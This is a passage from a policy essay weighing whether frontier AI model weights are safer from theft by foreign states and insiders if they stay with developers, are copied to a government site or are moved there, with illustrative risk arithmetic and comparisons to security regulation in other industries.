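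Suppose 0.03 of each copy's risk comes from a shared cause that would expose both at once, and the rest is independent. The total with an added copy is then about 0.22 instead of 0.24. If every theft of the government's copy coincided with a theft of the developer's, the total would be 0.20. Overlap therefore reduces the harm from adding a copy, but adding one still can't lower the total risk. Overlap also weakens the case for moving the weights, because the move leaves the developer's weaknesses behind only if the agency doesn't bring in the same suppliers and staff.

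A thief with limited resources might also attack only the easier target. A second copy at a much better guarded site would then add little risk, since outside hackers would keep attacking the developer. This is a fair defence of copies like the one at Los Alamos, but it doesn't cover insiders, because a disgruntled administrator at the government site would steal the copy held there.

Next, suppose a national store attracts more effort from foreign states, as Forethought fears, and g doubles to 0.10. Adding a copy then raises the total risk to 0.28, and to offset that, help would have to cut the developer's own risk from 0.20 to about 0.11. Moving the weights still halves the risk. In this example, moving them reduces the risk unless the attackers' extra effort at least quadruples g.

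Storing several companies' weights together would also change the pattern of losses. If three developers each faced a 0.20 risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 0.49, and an average of 0.6 models would be stolen. A single store with a 0.10 risk would lose an average of 0.3 models, but one theft could take all three. The single store should appeal more to people who think one stolen frontier model is nearly as bad as three than to people who care about the total number stolen.

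The formula also assumes that the government has the weights from the start, but a developer has to train a model before handing it over. If the developer held the weights for the first three months of the year and the government for the other nine, with each holder's risk spread evenly over the year, the chance of a theft would be about 0.09, not 0.05. Moving the weights also does not undo an earlier theft.

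Finally, moving the weights leaves the developer's research where it was. It would not have prevented the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI or the theft at Google, both mentioned in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. It also would not have protected conversations in the room where OpenAI found a recorder. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, staff used the room to discuss the company's dealings with governments as well as its research, so a spy listening there might have heard about a plan to move the weights.

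As a rough calculation, suppose the weights have a 0.20 chance of being stolen if they stay with the developer and a 0.05 chance if they move to the government. Suppose also that the developer's research has a 0.20 chance of being stolen either way, and that this would do half as much damage as losing the weights. Counting a theft of the weights as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 if the weights stay and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 if they move. Moving them cuts the expected loss from weight theft by three quarters, but the total by only half.

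### Whether a developer could give up its weights

A developer needs its weights to answer customers' questions, improve the model and build the next one. If it handed over the only copy of a model on sale, the government would have to run the commercial service or shut it down. No existing arrangement comes close to this. Los Alamos has an additional copy, and perhaps more than one, since the announcement from NNSA (2025), the agency that oversees the laboratory, refers to OpenAI's reasoning "models" in the plural.

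A transfer would disrupt fewer people if it covered only unreleased models. According to the Cipher Brief article, these are also the most valuable target, because they are ahead of anything a rival can buy access to. But the article notes that companies use such models to speed up their own research, and that a model might supply training data for its successors. Taking the model away would slow this work unless the researchers went with it, in which case the government would be running a research project as well as storing the weights.

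Agencies would still need company engineers, as they have at Los Alamos and in the Pentagon's classified work, because most people who know how to run a frontier model well work for the companies that build them. If those engineers administered the government's copy, the site would depend on staff from the companies that the transfer was supposed to make irrelevant, though the government could vet and monitor them more closely.

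Verifying that the developer has deleted every copy is hard, because training produces many saved versions of a model, and backups and the servers that answer customers contain further copies. If the developer missed one, the weights would have been copied rather than moved, and the risk in the example would be up to 0.24 while everyone involved believed it was 0.05. A forgotten copy could also be easier to steal than the one the company used to guard.

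The government has some legal basis for forcing a transfer, but it is uncertain. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that the government might also use the law to control so much computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model, though people dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. She takes no position on whether a national project is a good idea, but she recommends that any such project plan in advance for the theft of its weights, so she doesn't assume that government custody would bring g to zero.

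A full transfer is thus possible for a model that the government commissions or that nobody intends to sell. For models that companies depend on for revenue, a push for custody would probably lead to an added copy, which is the riskiest arrangement in the table.

### What leaving the weights with the developer would have to achieve

The remaining option leaves the weights with the developer, while the government enforces security standards and provides counterintelligence help. To match a successful move in the example, this would have to cut the developer's risk from 0.20 to 0.05. If a national store attracted more attacks and its risk rose to 0.10, halving the developer's risk would be enough.

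Even halving the risk could be hard. The Cipher Brief article reports that some experts think nobody can currently use commercial security products to defend an internet-connected system against a state. A developer that serves customers online might therefore be unable to reduce its risk below a certain level. The same limit would apply to an agency that took over the service, so this is mainly an argument for isolating the best models, whoever holds them.

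Government help would be most useful where companies can't get the information themselves. The Cipher Brief article suggests that intelligence agencies should look for foreign operations against AI developers and pass on what they find through classified briefings, as they already do for some operators of critical infrastructure. It also proposes one lead agency for the AI industry, which could offer security services like those the Energy Department provides to electricity companies. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing, quoted by Constantin, that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. An intelligence agency might recognise such an applicant even if the company's reference checks didn't expose them.

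Companies are also taking their own steps to reduce the risk. According to Constantin, Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and screened-off areas. Nobody has published evidence of how well these measures work. If they reduce d, they also reduce the benefit of moving the weights, which is the difference between d and g.

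### What other industries' security rules suggest

The United States has long required private companies to protect things whose loss would harm other people. Mitch and colleagues found several ways such rules fail. Defence contracting is the closest comparison for AI weights, since many of the same foreign spies are after the contractors' files.

The Pentagon at first let contractors certify for themselves that they followed its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 auditors checked a sample and found that contractors did not apply the rules consistently. Some lacked multifactor login, and others were poor at finding and fixing software flaws or at protecting sensitive information. The Pentagon then decided to require independent assessments of many contractors. It issued the final rule only in October 2024, more than five years after the audit, and frontier developers release several generations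 of models in that time.

This is good evidence that AI developers shouldn't assess their own security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes independent examiners, which would avoid that problem, and gives federal agencies six months to publish the rules the examiners would apply. Six months looks optimistic next to the contractors' five years, though far fewer companies would be involved.

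Contractors that handle classified information follow stricter and more detailed rules. A firm that breaks them can lose its permission to do classified work, and people who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that such rules were easy to follow because they left little room for doubt. Others found detailed rules too rigid, and one expert warned that companies start just checking off requirements and assume they are secure. This is a real danger for weights, since the CIA's hacking network had passed its official security review while its users were sharing administrator passwords.

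Nuclear power has the strongest enforcement. A plant can't operate without a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke it. Operators must report events that could compromise security, and the commission sends inspectors where problems recur. If a developer needed a licence to train or run its most capable models, it would have a similar reason to take security seriously. But inspectors would have to keep up with systems that change every few months, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades.

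The chemical industry is an example of what happens when the government doesn't maintain its security rules. High-risk plants had to meet 18 security goals and could choose how, subject to official review of their plans. This let a university laboratory and a large factory protect themselves differently. But a review found that the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for the plants in more than a decade. In 2023 the legal authority for the rules expired. Companies that had complied would still have had their fences and locks, but the government could no longer enforce any of the rules, including those on maintenance.

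Health care rules failed mainly because there were too few inspectors. The rules cover more than a million organisations, but at one point the number of federal investigators fell to 60. When officials began checking organisations that hadn't reported a problem, they found widespread failures. This shortage would be easier to avoid with AI, because the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues describe would cover only developers that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. A team of 60 could watch a few companies very closely if its members understood the technology.

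None of this shows how much standards would reduce the chance of theft. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on actual security to conclude which kind of regime protects best, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers. Their cases are better evidence of what makes companies follow rules than of whether those rules stop a foreign intelligence service.

### The current American version

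President Trump's order of June 2026 contains parts of this approach. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as a notable shift for an administration that had been almost entirely hands-off, and says it gives the NSA and the Treasury central roles. The order also directs agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences within 30 days, which is as relevant to g as to d.

As of October, the administration still hadn't published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that nobody has said which agency checks whether companies keep their commitments, or what counts as breaking them. Cato, a libertarian think tank, is mainly worried about officials having too much power over companies. It says the administration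 has already imposed export controls on one leading AI developer with little justification, and that an official has said this will probably happen again to companies that don't cooperate.

Security would suffer from the same vagueness. The government can evidently punish a developer, but without published requirements, that threat gives companies more reason to please officials than to protect their weights. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, has called state espionage a reality that AI companies and the government must guard against. According to Asianet Newsable, the force's first meeting set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. These committees could become the missing parts of a regime, but they don't protect anything yet.

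### The cost in speed and staff

Strict standards would slow developers down. With a 10 percent slowdown, the figure Aschenbrenner uses in his example, they would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. The Cipher Brief article puts China seven to ten months behind the United States. If the lead is eight months and a theft would erase it, cutting the yearly chance of theft from 0.20 to 0.05 would save 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 months a year on average, the same amount lost to the slowdown.

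With these invented numbers, the benefit of the security only equals the harm from the slowdown, so someone who cares mainly about staying ahead of China could reasonably support or oppose it. The case for it is stronger for anyone who also fears criminals or terrorists getting the weights. It is weaker if the slowdown is larger than 10 percent, or if a theft would give China less than the whole lead. Moving the weights to the government would also slow research, probably by more, because researchers would lose easy access to their own model.

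Smaller companies would find the rules hardest to afford. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the rules for defence contractors as a serious barrier to federal work. A threshold based on computing power would spare most of them, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for strong security at about the time it could least afford to. Slow approvals can also weaken security. The federal security review for cloud services took so long that some agencies used uncertified providers.

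The effect on staffing depends on how many people the rules cover. Deep background checks on the few dozen people who can access the weights would be a nuisance, but extending them to every researcher would cause the same delays and loss of foreign staff that count against a national project. The government would also need examiners who understand both AI and espionage, and would have to compete for them with the companies being examined, which already recruit from the intelligence agencies.
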